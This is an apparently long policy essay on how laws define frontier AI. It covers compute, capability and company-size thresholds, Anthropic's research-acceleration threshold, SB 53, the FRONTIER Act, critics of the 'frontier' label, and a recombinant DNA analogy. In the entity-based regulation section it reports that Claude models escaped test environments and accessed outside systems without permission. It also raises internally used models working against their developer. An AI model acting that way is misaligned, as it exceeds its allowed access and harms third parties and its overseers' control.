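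No developer had officially reported training a model with that much compute, so the clause would have required a company to compare its planned model with one that perhaps did not exist, by extrapolating from smaller models. After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced the clause with a minimum training cost of $100 million. The new clause narrowed the bill by exempting models that used a lot of compute but cost less than that to train, whereas the capability clause had widened it to cover strong models that used little compute.

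### Anthropic's AI research threshold

Two documents that Anthropic issued in November 2026 show how much judgement a capability threshold can need. The company's policy sets a threshold for AI research, meant to identify when AI systems greatly speed up the development of their successors. On 9 November Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 with a system card stating that it did not consider the model to have met this threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later it filed *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) for its first public sale of shares. In that filing, Anthropic told investors it had determined that it had met the threshold.

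The two documents are consistent. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), which quotes both, explains that a company can meet the policy's threshold in two ways. The first is to have a model that could replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at a competitive price. According to the Mythos 5.2 card, the model did not seem close to this, and METR also thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. The second is for Anthropic to observe, or expect, progress across models at twice the baseline rate, so that one year brings two years' worth of progress. The filing relied on the second, and on expectations of future models rather than observations of current ones.

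The doubling can't be measured directly, because the baseline is the progress that Anthropic would have made without significant help from AI, which nobody can observe. The policy also calls for a comparison with the fastest sustained progress that the company has seen without such help. Automation, rather than extra staff or chips, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

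A small difference in the estimated baseline can decide whether a company crosses the threshold. Suppose its models gain 19.7 points in a year on some index. If the company estimates that they would have gained 10 points without AI, progress has sped up by a factor of 1.97, which is below the threshold. An estimate of 9.8 points gives a factor of 2.01, which is above it.

The real figures were about that close. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR reviewed the unredacted version and, according to Zinner, calculated that the report's figures implied 1.97. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Mowshowitz disputed the Mythos 5.2 card's conclusion, pointing to a METR estimate from a few days earlier that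 AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as three.

Anthropic also can't settle whether AI has doubled the pace of progress by asking its staff how much faster they work. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that if AI made every employee work four times as fast, AI progress would speed up only about 1.75 times, because experiments still take computing time however quickly people write the code. Even a large gain in productivity might therefore fall short of a doubling, and the answer depends on how one converts faster work into faster progress.

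Outside evaluators have to combine many kinds of evidence. For the earlier Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It also ran a few tests of its own. Tests alone may not be enough, since METR (2026) had been unable to put an upper limit on the abilities of Mythos 5 with the tasks it used.

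A company has a sensible reason to act on expectations, because if it waits for proof, it may take its precautions too late. By the time benchmark results show that progress has sped up, the research behind it is already over, and Anthropic acknowledged in its filings that it had previously failed to notice an acceleration until afterwards. But outsiders cannot easily check a forecast. Anthropic kept some of its forecasts out of METR's published assessment on the ground that such details could help other AI developers, and in the filing it did not identify the future models or say how much acceleration it expected from them.

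A company can rewrite even an absolute threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists changes to the company's thresholds for both AI research and new biological and chemical weapons. The consequences of crossing a threshold can change too. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped a pledge to stop training at a given threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. For the AI research threshold, Zinner describes plans to record critical development work, look for security threats from both people and AI systems, and publish reports for outside review. A regulator could adopt Anthropic's threshold but attach quite different duties to it.

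### A definition for the standards centre to maintain

Maldonado proposes that the US Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body for AI testing and standards, to develop a definition of frontier models with the private sector. The definition would be based on capabilities relevant to the risks that frontier laws address, such as mass casualties and billion-dollar damage, and the centre would update it regularly. A single national definition could also keep the states' definitions from diverging.

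One advantage of the proposal over a number in a statute is that the centre could take account of distilled models and new training methods without waiting for legislators. The same definition would also apply to every company, whereas each now writes its own thresholds.

But Maldonado wants the definition both to follow the dangerous capabilities and to cover a relatively small number of models. These aims may conflict, because a class defined by danger tends to grow as more models gain those capabilities. To keep it small, the centre would have to raise the standard or cover only the leading models, and either change would exempt models that were dangerous enough to regulate a year before. Congress would have to say which aim comes first.

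Rulemaking is also slow. US agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, take public comments and respond to them, which according to *Legal Considerations* can take several months to several years. White House review of important rules typically adds several more months. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 ten weeks apart. A relative definition that named particular models or scores could be out of date before it took effect, unless Congress allowed a faster procedure.

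An absolute definition would hold up better, because the ability to help an amateur make a nerve agent does not become less dangerous when a new model comes out. But the tests for that ability need frequent revision, so Congress could name the dangerous abilities in the statute and leave the centre to choose the tests and passing marks. *Legal Considerations* describes a similar division, in which legislators supply a general definition and an agency keeps a more technical one up to date.

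Congress would need to explicitly give the centre the power to define "frontier model". In 2010 the US Department of Energy decided that a "small electric motor" could have up to 3 horsepower, and manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was not small. The department won because courts at the time accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024. If Congress now used the term "frontier model" in a law without clearly authorising the centre to define it, a developer whose model only just met the centre's definition could ask a judge to decide what the term means. If Congress authorised the centre only to set compute thresholds, the centre might be unable to switch to a better measure.

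## Drawing the line around the largest developers

A developer threshold applies duties to companies above a set level of revenue or spending, regardless of what any one of their models can do. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the full case for this approach. They accept that frontier AI needs its own rules but would apply them to the companies building the most advanced systems, because companies change more slowly than models and are easier for legislators to track.

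### Risks that arise across a company

Some dangers come from how a developer runs its business or from its models in combination, rather than from any one model. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that guards a powerful algorithm so badly that a foreign adversary steals it and trains strong models of its own. Another developer might fail to vet its staff and hire a saboteur. Rules about how a company handles its models would miss both failures. Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. A company might have a skilled autonomous agent that knows no dangerous biology and a much weaker model that does, and each might pass its own safety test.

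A company may also use some models only internally, perhaps to trade on financial markets, train its next model or watch its own networks for intruders. If a model that trains other models or watches the network works against its developer, the damage can spread to everything the company builds afterwards. A duty that begins when a model goes on sale comes too late to prevent this.

Recent incidents give the argument some support. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar testing incidents. Company-wide rules might not have prevented these failures, but they occurred inside the companies, not among their customers.

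Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. The United States regulates medicines product by product, but it regulates many financial firms as institutions, because a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. A pill already sold rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later. The comparison suits a chatbot that its developer runs and updates every day, but it suits a downloadable model less well because the developer has little control over it after release.

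The paper counts five to ten American firms at the frontier, few enough for a small agency to know each one well. These firms almost certainly build the strongest models, but whether they also account for most of the danger depends on how quickly other developers catch up.

### The case against model-by-model triggers

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example of a compute threshold failing is o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in September 2024 and trained to reason through a problem before answering. It beat many larger models at mathematics and coding, though its training almost certainly used far fewer than 10^26 operations. A threshold based on training compute does not account for the extra computation such models use when answering, or for what hundreds of them can do as a team.

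It can also be unclear which operations to count. If a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy, the law has to specify whether the repeated work counts twice. If a model keeps learning after release, it has to specify whether all the computation used to run the model counts as training. A model above the threshold might also discover a more efficient design, which the company then uses to train a successor below the threshold. Legislators could settle each of these issues, but different states might settle them differently, and companies would have a reason to prefer whichever reading left their models out.

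They object to capability triggers for another reason. If a law applied only to developers whose models had shown a dangerous ability, developers would have an incentive not to look for one. The law would also be circular, since part of its purpose is to find out which abilities are dangerous. These are strong objections to using a capability test to decide who is regulated. They are weaker when a developer is already covered and must run the tests anyway, and the results only determine which safeguards it needs.

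Model-based rules also have to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust their models, combine them and connect them to other software, and it would be absurd to demand a full report after every change. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered company instead report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it has found in anything it is training, storing or running. It would also report major decisions it made between those dates. The law would then not need to define a new model.

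### What would trigger the duties

Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They also mention counting only spending on compute, or combining the two measures. Another option is a hybrid, in which training a single model above 10^26 FLOP makes the whole company subject to the rules. They think this could be a sensible intermediate step, though it would keep some of the weaknesses of a compute threshold.

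*Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a draft statute by Ball (2025), set a much lower bar of $1 billion over 36 months. A company spending a steady $350 million a year would reach it after three years but would never meet the paper's test. Covered companies would have to publish a safety framework that stated which models it applied to and justified any exclusions.

A spending test still requires some definition of frontier AI, because it has to specify which spending counts. Under both texts, spending counts if it goes toward broadly capable models whose reasoning or adaptability is comparable to typical human cognition, a much vaguer standard than 10^26 FLOP. But the vagueness matters only for companies near the spending threshold. A company that spends $10 billion a year on such models is covered however it classifies a few marginal projects.

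### Revenue and spending tiers

California's SB 53 defines a "large" frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year (Mayer Brown, 2025). *More on SB 53* notes that this includes all the company's revenue, not just what it earns from AI. An earlier version of the bill set the figure at $100 million, and *SB 53 FAQs* reported only two known developers that met both that revenue test and the compute threshold.

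Every frontier developer in California must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

The federal FRONTIER Act, now before the US House of Representatives, would add a third tier and a spending test. The June 2026 draft from which it developed used revenue alone, with tiers at $50 million and $500 million a year, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. Under the bill, a developer would reach a higher tier only by meeting both the revenue and spending thresholds. Both totals would cover the previous 36 months and include the developer's affiliates. Developers in each tier would also have the duties of the tiers below.

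| Tier | Revenue | AI spending | Duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; register with the government; have an annual outside audit; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
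| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a government-licensed organisation to assess whether its safety practices are adequate |

The auditor and the licensed organisation do different jobs. Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, compares the audit to checking that a student has written a complete essay on the right topic. In this comparison, the licensed organisation has to judge whether the essay's argument is good. The organisation would have access to the company's full records and report to the company and the government every six months.

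The government's emergency powers would apply to frontier developers of any size. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, or restrict the model's use.

### A large company with no frontier model

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both apply a size test only to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. A very large company with no such model is therefore not a frontier developer.

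Take an invented retailer with $80 billion in annual revenue, which has spent $12 billion on AI over the past three years. Its largest model has 400 billion parameters, all active, and the company trained it on 25 trillion tokens:

6 × (400 × 10^9) × (25 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^25 FLOP

The retailer has no duties under either text, not even to report a serious incident, and it would still have none if it let thousands of copies of the model run its warehouses and payments. Training four such models, using 2.4 × 10^26 operations in all, would not change this, because the threshold applies to each model separately. Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion test would cover the retailer if it spent enough on advanced general-purpose models.

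Suppose the retailer trains its model with another 5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^26. The retailer becomes a large frontier developer under California law, and under the FRONTIER Act it would go from having no duties to being in the top tier. Yet its security, its staff and the way it uses AI may not have changed.

The compute gate is still useful, however, because the FRONTIER Act counts spending on any kind of AI. Without the gate, its spending tiers could include a carmaker that had spent billions on self-driving software but never trained a general-purpose model. If lawmakers removed the gate, they would have to narrow the spending that counts, as Ball and Ramakrishnan do, and accept their vaguer definition.

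### Six companies by name

The White House has used a simpler method, getting particular companies to sign an agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and OpenAI's president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls on companies that train and deploy frontier models to monitor them through internal controls, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. Most of these duties apply to the company as a whole, much as Ball and Ramakrishnan recommended.

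In early December the six companies agreed to deadlines. By 31 December each is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The commitments are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

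A list of names makes clear who is covered, without anyone having to count operations or classify spending. But it covers only companies that are willing to sign. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) reported that the heads of Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House lunch where the accord was agreed, yet their companies did not sign it. A company that catches up with the six next year will be outside the accord unless it joins. The signatories also helped shape the terms, which include no penalties. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg circulated the draft.

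### Hard cases for a size test

A company might split itself up to stay below a threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law has long experience with this. Courts can disregard a sham separation between companies, and bank regulators look at who controls whom. With so few firms at the frontier, an artificial split would also be conspicuous. SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), counts any company under common control, direct or indirect, as an affiliate. xAI is now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026), so money from rocket launches counts towards xAI's revenue.

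The FRONTIER Act's wording is weaker. It defines affiliates by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. A court might well read the clause more broadly, and Congress could easily fix the wording.

A bigger gap involves research labs that spend heavily and sell almost nothing. King warns that a lab could spend well over $10 billion before earning any revenue and still escape the FRONTIER Act's top tier. With revenue of $50 million or less, it would also escape the middle tier and need neither a safety framework nor an audit. King wants either high revenue or high spending to be enough for the top tier. That would cover the lab, but it would also cover a supermarket chain with $6 billion in revenue that trained one model above the compute threshold, perhaps for less than $100 million. A test based on spending alone, like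 the one in Ball's draft, would cover the lab but not the supermarket chain.

Spending is also a better measure than revenue for universities. A university with a large hospital may take in billions of dollars a year while its AI researchers struggle to pay for computing, so a test based on its total revenue would treat it like a big technology company. Hardly any academic group could spend $1 billion on AI in three years. However, a spending test could miss a university that trained a large model on a public computing cluster it used for free.

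Foreign developers are harder to assess, because an American regulator may be unable to see their accounts. The FRONTIER Act also counts only spending "in interstate or foreign commerce", which in American law normally means trade between states or with other countries. A Chinese company that paid Chinese engineers to train a model in Chinese data centres could argue that none of this spending counted. Ball and Ramakrishnan focus mainly on American firms, and argue partly that company-wide rules would help stop foreign rivals from stealing those firms' secrets. Preventing theft may slow foreign developers down, but it places no duties on them.

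The most difficult case is a small company with a strong distilled model. Suppose a company of ten people distils a leading model for less than $1 million in computing, and the result can help an amateur make a known weapon. The company is far below every revenue and spending threshold, and below the compute threshold. King suggests that a model could also qualify through its benchmark scores, which would bring the company into the FRONTIER Act's lowest tier if the government knew about the model. Rules could require large developers to make their models harder to distil, though developers probably couldn't prevent distillation entirely.

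Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that if dangerous abilities spread this widely, regulating the largest developers will not be enough. They argue that it will still be necessary, because the most advanced systems will pose new risks and may be needed to defend against older ones. For models behind the frontier, they consider separate rules for a second group of companies, limits on who may possess a powerful model, and heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. They favour the last but admit that they have no very good answer. Much therefore depends on how long small companies take to copy a dangerous ability after a large one first reaches it, because governments would have that time to strengthen their defences.

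## Rejecting the frontier as the line

Thresholds based on compute, capability or company size all rest on the assumption that the most advanced AI needs its own rules. Many critics reject that assumption. They object to the word "frontier", to how the category draws attention away from people AI is already harming, and to the advantages it gives the companies inside it. Most would rather regulate what organisations do with AI, however advanced the system is. These objections are separate, since someone could dislike the word and still want special rules for the strongest models.

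### The word "frontier"

In *The harms of terminology*, Helfrich (2024) argues for dropping the term "frontier AI". She objects to its colonial image of empty land, its promise of progress and the credit it gives to a few firms. According to Ravindran and colleagues' summary, she also regards the term as hype that names something hypothetical and turns attention from actual harms to existential risk.

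In American history, the frontier was the edge of white settlement. People already lived on the land beyond it, and thinking of that land as empty made their claims easier for settlers to ignore. *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (Schneier on Security, 2024), an essay by Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, traces the idea to the historian Frederick Jackson Turner, who thought westward expansion explained American culture, government and self-reliance. From the 1980s, historians such as Patricia Nelson Limerick drew attention to the racial, gender and class conflicts in that story. In AI, the closest equivalent to the supposedly empty land is the writing, pictures and personal data that developers use for training. Companies that collect this material would look like explorers if it were unclaimed, but other people made it, and many of them still have rights in it.

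Calling the largest models "frontier" also implies that AI advances in one direction and that everybody else is behind. In the talk *Bigger, Better, and Shinier*, Jernite (2026), head of machine learning and society at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that a single frontier suggests bigger is better and that development belongs in a few centres. Jernite listed other frontiers on which different organisations lead, including low training costs, openness, speed and small size. For example, Jernite said that a model from the Chinese company Weibo with only 1.5 billion parameters matched Claude 4 in mathematics and coding. Hugging Face distributes open models, many of them small, so it has commercial reasons to prefer this view, though that doesn't make the view wrong.

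The label "frontier" also credits a handful of companies as pioneers, although their models depend on decades of public research and on text written by millions of other people. Even the danger-based definition can flatter these companies, because it implies that a product that might threaten public safety is powerful. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) connects the multiple meanings of AI terms with hype and power. "Frontier" fits that description well, because a company can use it to mean "best" to customers and "dangerous enough to need expert handling" to legislators.

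Replacing the word would meet most of these objections. The EU's term "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" serves the same legal purpose without evoking settlers, and a compute threshold would pick out the same models under either name. But names can affect which rules people think of. *Concepts in advanced AI governance* cites research in which policymakers favoured definitions of AI based on human-like performance, while AI researchers favoured definitions based on technical function. Those who ran the study suggested that this preference might incline policymakers towards future threats. This is plausible, but a difference in preferred definitions doesn't necessarily lead to a difference in laws.

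### Harms that already exist

The argument about attention was most public just before the Bletchley summit. On 30 October 2023, more than 100 civil society organisations sent the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, an open letter complaining that the summit had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI", according to Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023). Connected by Data coordinated the letter with the Open Rights Group and the Trades Union Congress (TUC), whose Kate Bell pointed out that AI was already influencing who got hired and fired. In a passage reproduced by UNI Global Union, the signatories wrote that for millions of people the harms "are felt in the here and now". In Amnesty International's *Global UK artificial intelligence summit must not ignore severe rights harms* (2023), Damini Satija, who led its work on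 algorithms, urged the government not to let speculation about existential threats lead the summit.

Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* lists harms that concern these critics, such as wrongful arrests, spreading surveillance, deepfake pornography, and discrimination in housing and criminal justice. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), which compares rival accounts of AI risk, describes a group of scholars who consider such harms the most urgent because they are already tied to power and inequality. Unlike a catastrophe that threatens everyone equally, a faulty fraud detector in a benefits office harms some people more than others, and the people it wrongly accuses usually have little say over whether the office keeps using it.

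Critics can accept that the risk of catastrophe is real and still object to drawing the line at the frontier, because legislators have limited time and regulators have limited staff. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) accepts that very capable systems could pose extreme risks but argues that more urgent harms should be dealt with first, especially as researchers' resources shrink. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil go further. They review the assumptions behind predictions of existential risk and conclude that the speculation itself hinders efforts to deal with AI's harms.

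A frontier threshold can also do more lasting damage than a badly ordered list of priorities, because it settles which systems a regulator examines at all. Suppose a benefits office trains a simple fraud detector with 50 adjustable settings on a million past cases, going through them 100 times. At six operations per setting per case, the usual estimate gives

6 × 50 × 10^6 × 100 = 3 × 10^10 operations

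A phone could do that much computation in seconds. The American threshold of 10^26 operations is about three million billion times higher, and no sensible adjustment would lower it enough to include the fraud detector. These critics consider the threshold's level irrelevant because the harm depends on whom the office uses the system on, what it does with the result and whether anyone can appeal. The amount of computation used in training doesn't show any of these things.

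### From "Safety" to "Security"

Britain gave the critics an example when it changed the remit of its AI Safety Institute. At the launch in November 2023, ministers said the institute would explore risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would study how people might use AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, mount cyberattacks, commit fraud or produce images of child sexual abuse, and a new team would research criminal misuse with the Home Office.

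Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the announcement a significant departure from the original mandate.

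Ten days later, Kyle (2025) replied in *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament, that the new name reflected the priorities the staff had "always focussed on". He added that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, through a competition, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, and through its work on AI assurance (ways of checking that systems are trustworthy). He also told the chair of a parliamentary committee, in the UK government's *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025), that the change matched what the public expected of such a body. His defence has some merit, since the scope of the Bletchley summit had left bias and misinformation to others from the start. But the launch announcement included a promise to look at both, and a competition for better tools is a modest substitute for a state laboratory with privileged access to the models.

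The episode is weaker evidence for the attention argument than it first appears. The institute took on more work on fraud and child abuse images, which are clearly present harms, and a criminal doesn't need a frontier model for either. So the government was separating security from fairness, and present harms fell on both sides of that boundary. The change ended any prospect of the institute examining how employers and public bodies treat people when they use AI. Its new partner, the Home Office, is responsible for policing and immigration, two of the areas where campaigners most want that kind of scrutiny.

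The renaming also doesn't show that work on catastrophe pushed out work on bias. Critics would need to show that ministers would otherwise have paid for work on bias. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda and colleagues (2025) wrote that scepticism about existential risk, including the claim that concern about it distracts from current problems, had received little rigorous treatment despite all the media coverage.

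### What the companies gain

The Bletchley letter complained about motive as well as attention. Its signatories described frontier systems as "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". Political scientists and economists call the general problem regulatory capture, in which an industry gets a law or a regulator to serve its own interests at the public's expense.

Being officially classed as a frontier developer brings standing. Governments invite these developers to summits and ask for their advice, and customers may treat the classification as a mark of quality. The companies can also become partners of the state that tests them. In the press release announcing the institute's new name, the UK government also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services and promised to seek similar agreements with other leading AI companies. None of this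 is improper, but a small developer or a charity that studies welfare algorithms doesn't get the same meetings.

Members may also be able to keep rivals out, because many of the costs of regulation are fixed. If every covered developer had to spend $5 million a year on reports, tests and lawyers, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it, while a newcomer with $20 million would spend 25% and might decide not to enter the market. The large company could rationally support this rule because it costs a competitor so much more relative to revenue. If the law required a licence, the established companies would also be the most likely to get one first.

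The people who warn most loudly about superintelligence are building it, and Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that they also benefit from the warnings, which turn immediate questions about corporate accountability, displaced workers and biased algorithms into abstract ones. *Frontier AI, Power and the Public Interest*, by Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues, contrasts the talk of historic transformation with what governments produced, which was mostly voluntary commitments, non-binding codes and light-touch national institutes. On this account, the companies gain from weak rules that make it look as if someone is dealing with the problem.

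Critics often accuse companies both of wanting weak rules and of wanting to shut out competitors. These complaints are hard to reconcile, because only strict rules would shut competitors out. A duty to publish a document once a year keeps hardly anyone out of a market. A company might want strict rules in one place and weak ones in another, but a critic has to decide which complaint applies to which law.

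A profit motive also doesn't make warnings about danger false, though it is a good reason to check a company's evidence. Jernite argues more carefully that AI companies have an incentive to overstate both what their systems can do and how threatening they are. If so, governments should get their evidence about danger from people who don't sell the models.

### Rules for uses and harms

Critics of the frontier category propose regulating AI by the harms it causes instead. Consumer Federation of America (2025) argues that because there is no one thing called AI, legislators should describe each harm accurately and fit the rule to it. A chatbot that talks to children and an algorithm that sets prices, for example, produce different outputs and hurt people in different ways.

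The EU's AI Act classifies systems as high-risk according to their use, regardless of training compute. Its list covers particular uses in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system belongs on it if, for example, a university uses it to decide admissions, a bank to score people's credit or a public authority to decide who gets a benefit. Listed systems that don't materially influence the decision, such as one that only sorts incoming documents, are exempt unless they profile individuals. Suppliers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and design the system so that a person can oversee it. Public bodies generally have to assess the effect on people's rights before they start using one.

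Several US states have laws of this kind. Maldonado names Colorado's statute on automated decision-making technology, California's rules on the same subject and Illinois's amendments to its Human Rights Act. The Illinois amendments, which took effect on 1 January 2026, prohibit employers from using AI that discriminates, even unintentionally, on grounds such as race or sex in decisions from recruitment to dismissal. Employers also may not use postal codes as a proxy for those grounds, and they must tell workers when they use AI for these decisions. Unlike the EU, which lists sensitive uses and requires precautions in advance, Illinois prohibits a discriminatory result and lets employers work out how to avoid it.

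Such rules stay useful as technology changes, because unfair dismissal is the same wrong whether the software behind it is a frontier model or a 20-year-old formula. They also put responsibility on the organisation that chose to use the system, and the injured person can usually identify that organisation. But someone still has to draw a line by deciding when a system "materially influences" a decision, and a list can cover too much or too little, just as a compute threshold can. A ban on discriminatory effects needs no list, but rejected applicants seldom see how the system treated everybody else, so they may never find out that they have a case.

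### How far the replies go

The simplest reply is that a government can have both kinds of rule. Maldonado treats them as separate layers. Frontier laws deal with catastrophic risk, while laws on discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data apply to how people use a system, and the two can refer to each other where that helps. The EU, California and Illinois already have both, so a frontier law doesn't legally displace a law about use.

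Two laws can coexist and still compete for the same inspectors' attention. Europe's record on this can be read either way. The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August 2026, the same year the EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses. Critics had feared this order, but the reported reasons for the delay were practical, and there is no sign that a preoccupation with catastrophe caused it. Having both laws fully resolves the concern about attention only where the rules for everyday harms have their own staff, money and deadlines.

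Defenders of the frontier category have a better reply to the proposal to drop it altogether, which is that some dangers arise before there is any use to regulate. If a spy steals a model from its developer, or a model misbehaves while the developer is still testing it, no employer or benefits office is involved. A person who wants help with a biological weapon is already breaking the law, and one success may be enough to cause great harm. Only the developer can reliably act beforehand. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that society is likely to be least prepared for what appears at the frontier.

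Looking ahead does invite bad predictions, but in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, the philosopher Seth Lazar defends it for futures that people can understand reasonably well from what they now know about AI and society. Some of the dangers that campaigners called remote in 2023 are now well within that range. Examples include Anthropic's CB-1 finding on known weapons and its models' unauthorised access to outside systems during testing. Even *Frontier Panic*, a critical essay published in Palladium in July 2026, accepts that fear of the frontier model, which it calls a "new object of fear and ambition", builds on real risks. Calling the dangers "hypothetical" therefore supports Helfrich's argument less than it once did.

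Still, this reply justifies less than people who use it sometimes think. It supports early duties for models that might be dangerous, which aren't necessarily the most advanced ones, and it gives no reason to make a benefits claimant wait.

Defenders answer the charge of capture by pointing out that frontier duties fall on the very companies accused of wanting them. California's SB 53 exempts smaller developers from its heaviest duties, so a newcomer avoids most of the fixed costs in the example above. That is a good answer to the charge that the rules keep rivals out, at least until a legislature extends the expensive duties to small developers or requires licences. It doesn't answer the complaint about weak rules, because a rich company may be content to publish and follow a safety framework that it wrote itself. Nor does it answer the concern that regulation raises these companies' standing,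 since a register of regulated frontier developers would also serve as a list of the most important AI companies in the world.

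## Recombinant DNA: which experiments the rules covered

Biologists had a similar argument in the 1970s over which experiments with recombinant DNA, a powerful new technique, needed special rules. In a typical experiment, a scientist cuts open a plasmid, a small ring of bacterial DNA, and mixes it with DNA from another organism, such as a frog. Some of the rings close up again with a piece of frog DNA inside. The scientist puts these rings into bacteria, which copy the frog DNA every time they divide. Talbot (1983), in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, points out that the added piece is usually one gene or less, while the bacterium has thousands of its own, so the result is far from an even mix of the two organisms.

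By the end of the decade, bacteria were making human insulin this way. Some biologists feared that the same technique might produce a dangerous microbe by accident, and nobody knew how likely that was. Over the next fifty years, regulators repeatedly changed which experiments the rules covered. The debate also shifted from which recombinant experiments were risky to whether the technique was the right thing to regulate.

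### The Berg letter

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He put the experiment off after Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, heard about the plan and telephoned to object. Pollack objected because SV40 can make human cells in a dish look like tumour cells, and the bacterium *E. coli*, which might end up carrying the virus's genes, lives in the human gut (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*).

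Two years later, biologists at a research conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and Berg chaired the committee it formed. In a letter published in *Science* on 26 July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), the committee asked scientists worldwide to defer two types of experiment.

Berg and colleagues asked scientists to stop two types of experiment. The first was building plasmids that might give bacteria antibiotic resistance or an ability to make toxins that they did not already have. This included new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics, unless plasmids with the same combination already existed in nature. The second was linking DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside a cell. For experiments with ordinary animal DNA, they asked only that scientists weigh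 their plans carefully, because animal cells often contain sequences that tumour viruses also have. They did not ask anyone to stop joining plant DNA to a plasmid or joining DNA from two harmless bacteria.

The boundary therefore depended on the technique, on what the added DNA might do, and on whether the same combination already occurred in nature, an idea that returned in nearly every later version. Berg and colleagues acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the pause.

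### Who came to Asilomar, and what they left out

The letter also called for an international meeting. Berg and four other scientists organised it at the Asilomar conference centre on the Californian coast, from 24 to 27 February 1975. About 150 people attended by invitation. They included 52 foreign scientists from 15 countries, 16 representatives of the press and 4 attorneys, according to the *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research. Almost nobody there represented laboratory technicians or people who lived near the laboratories.

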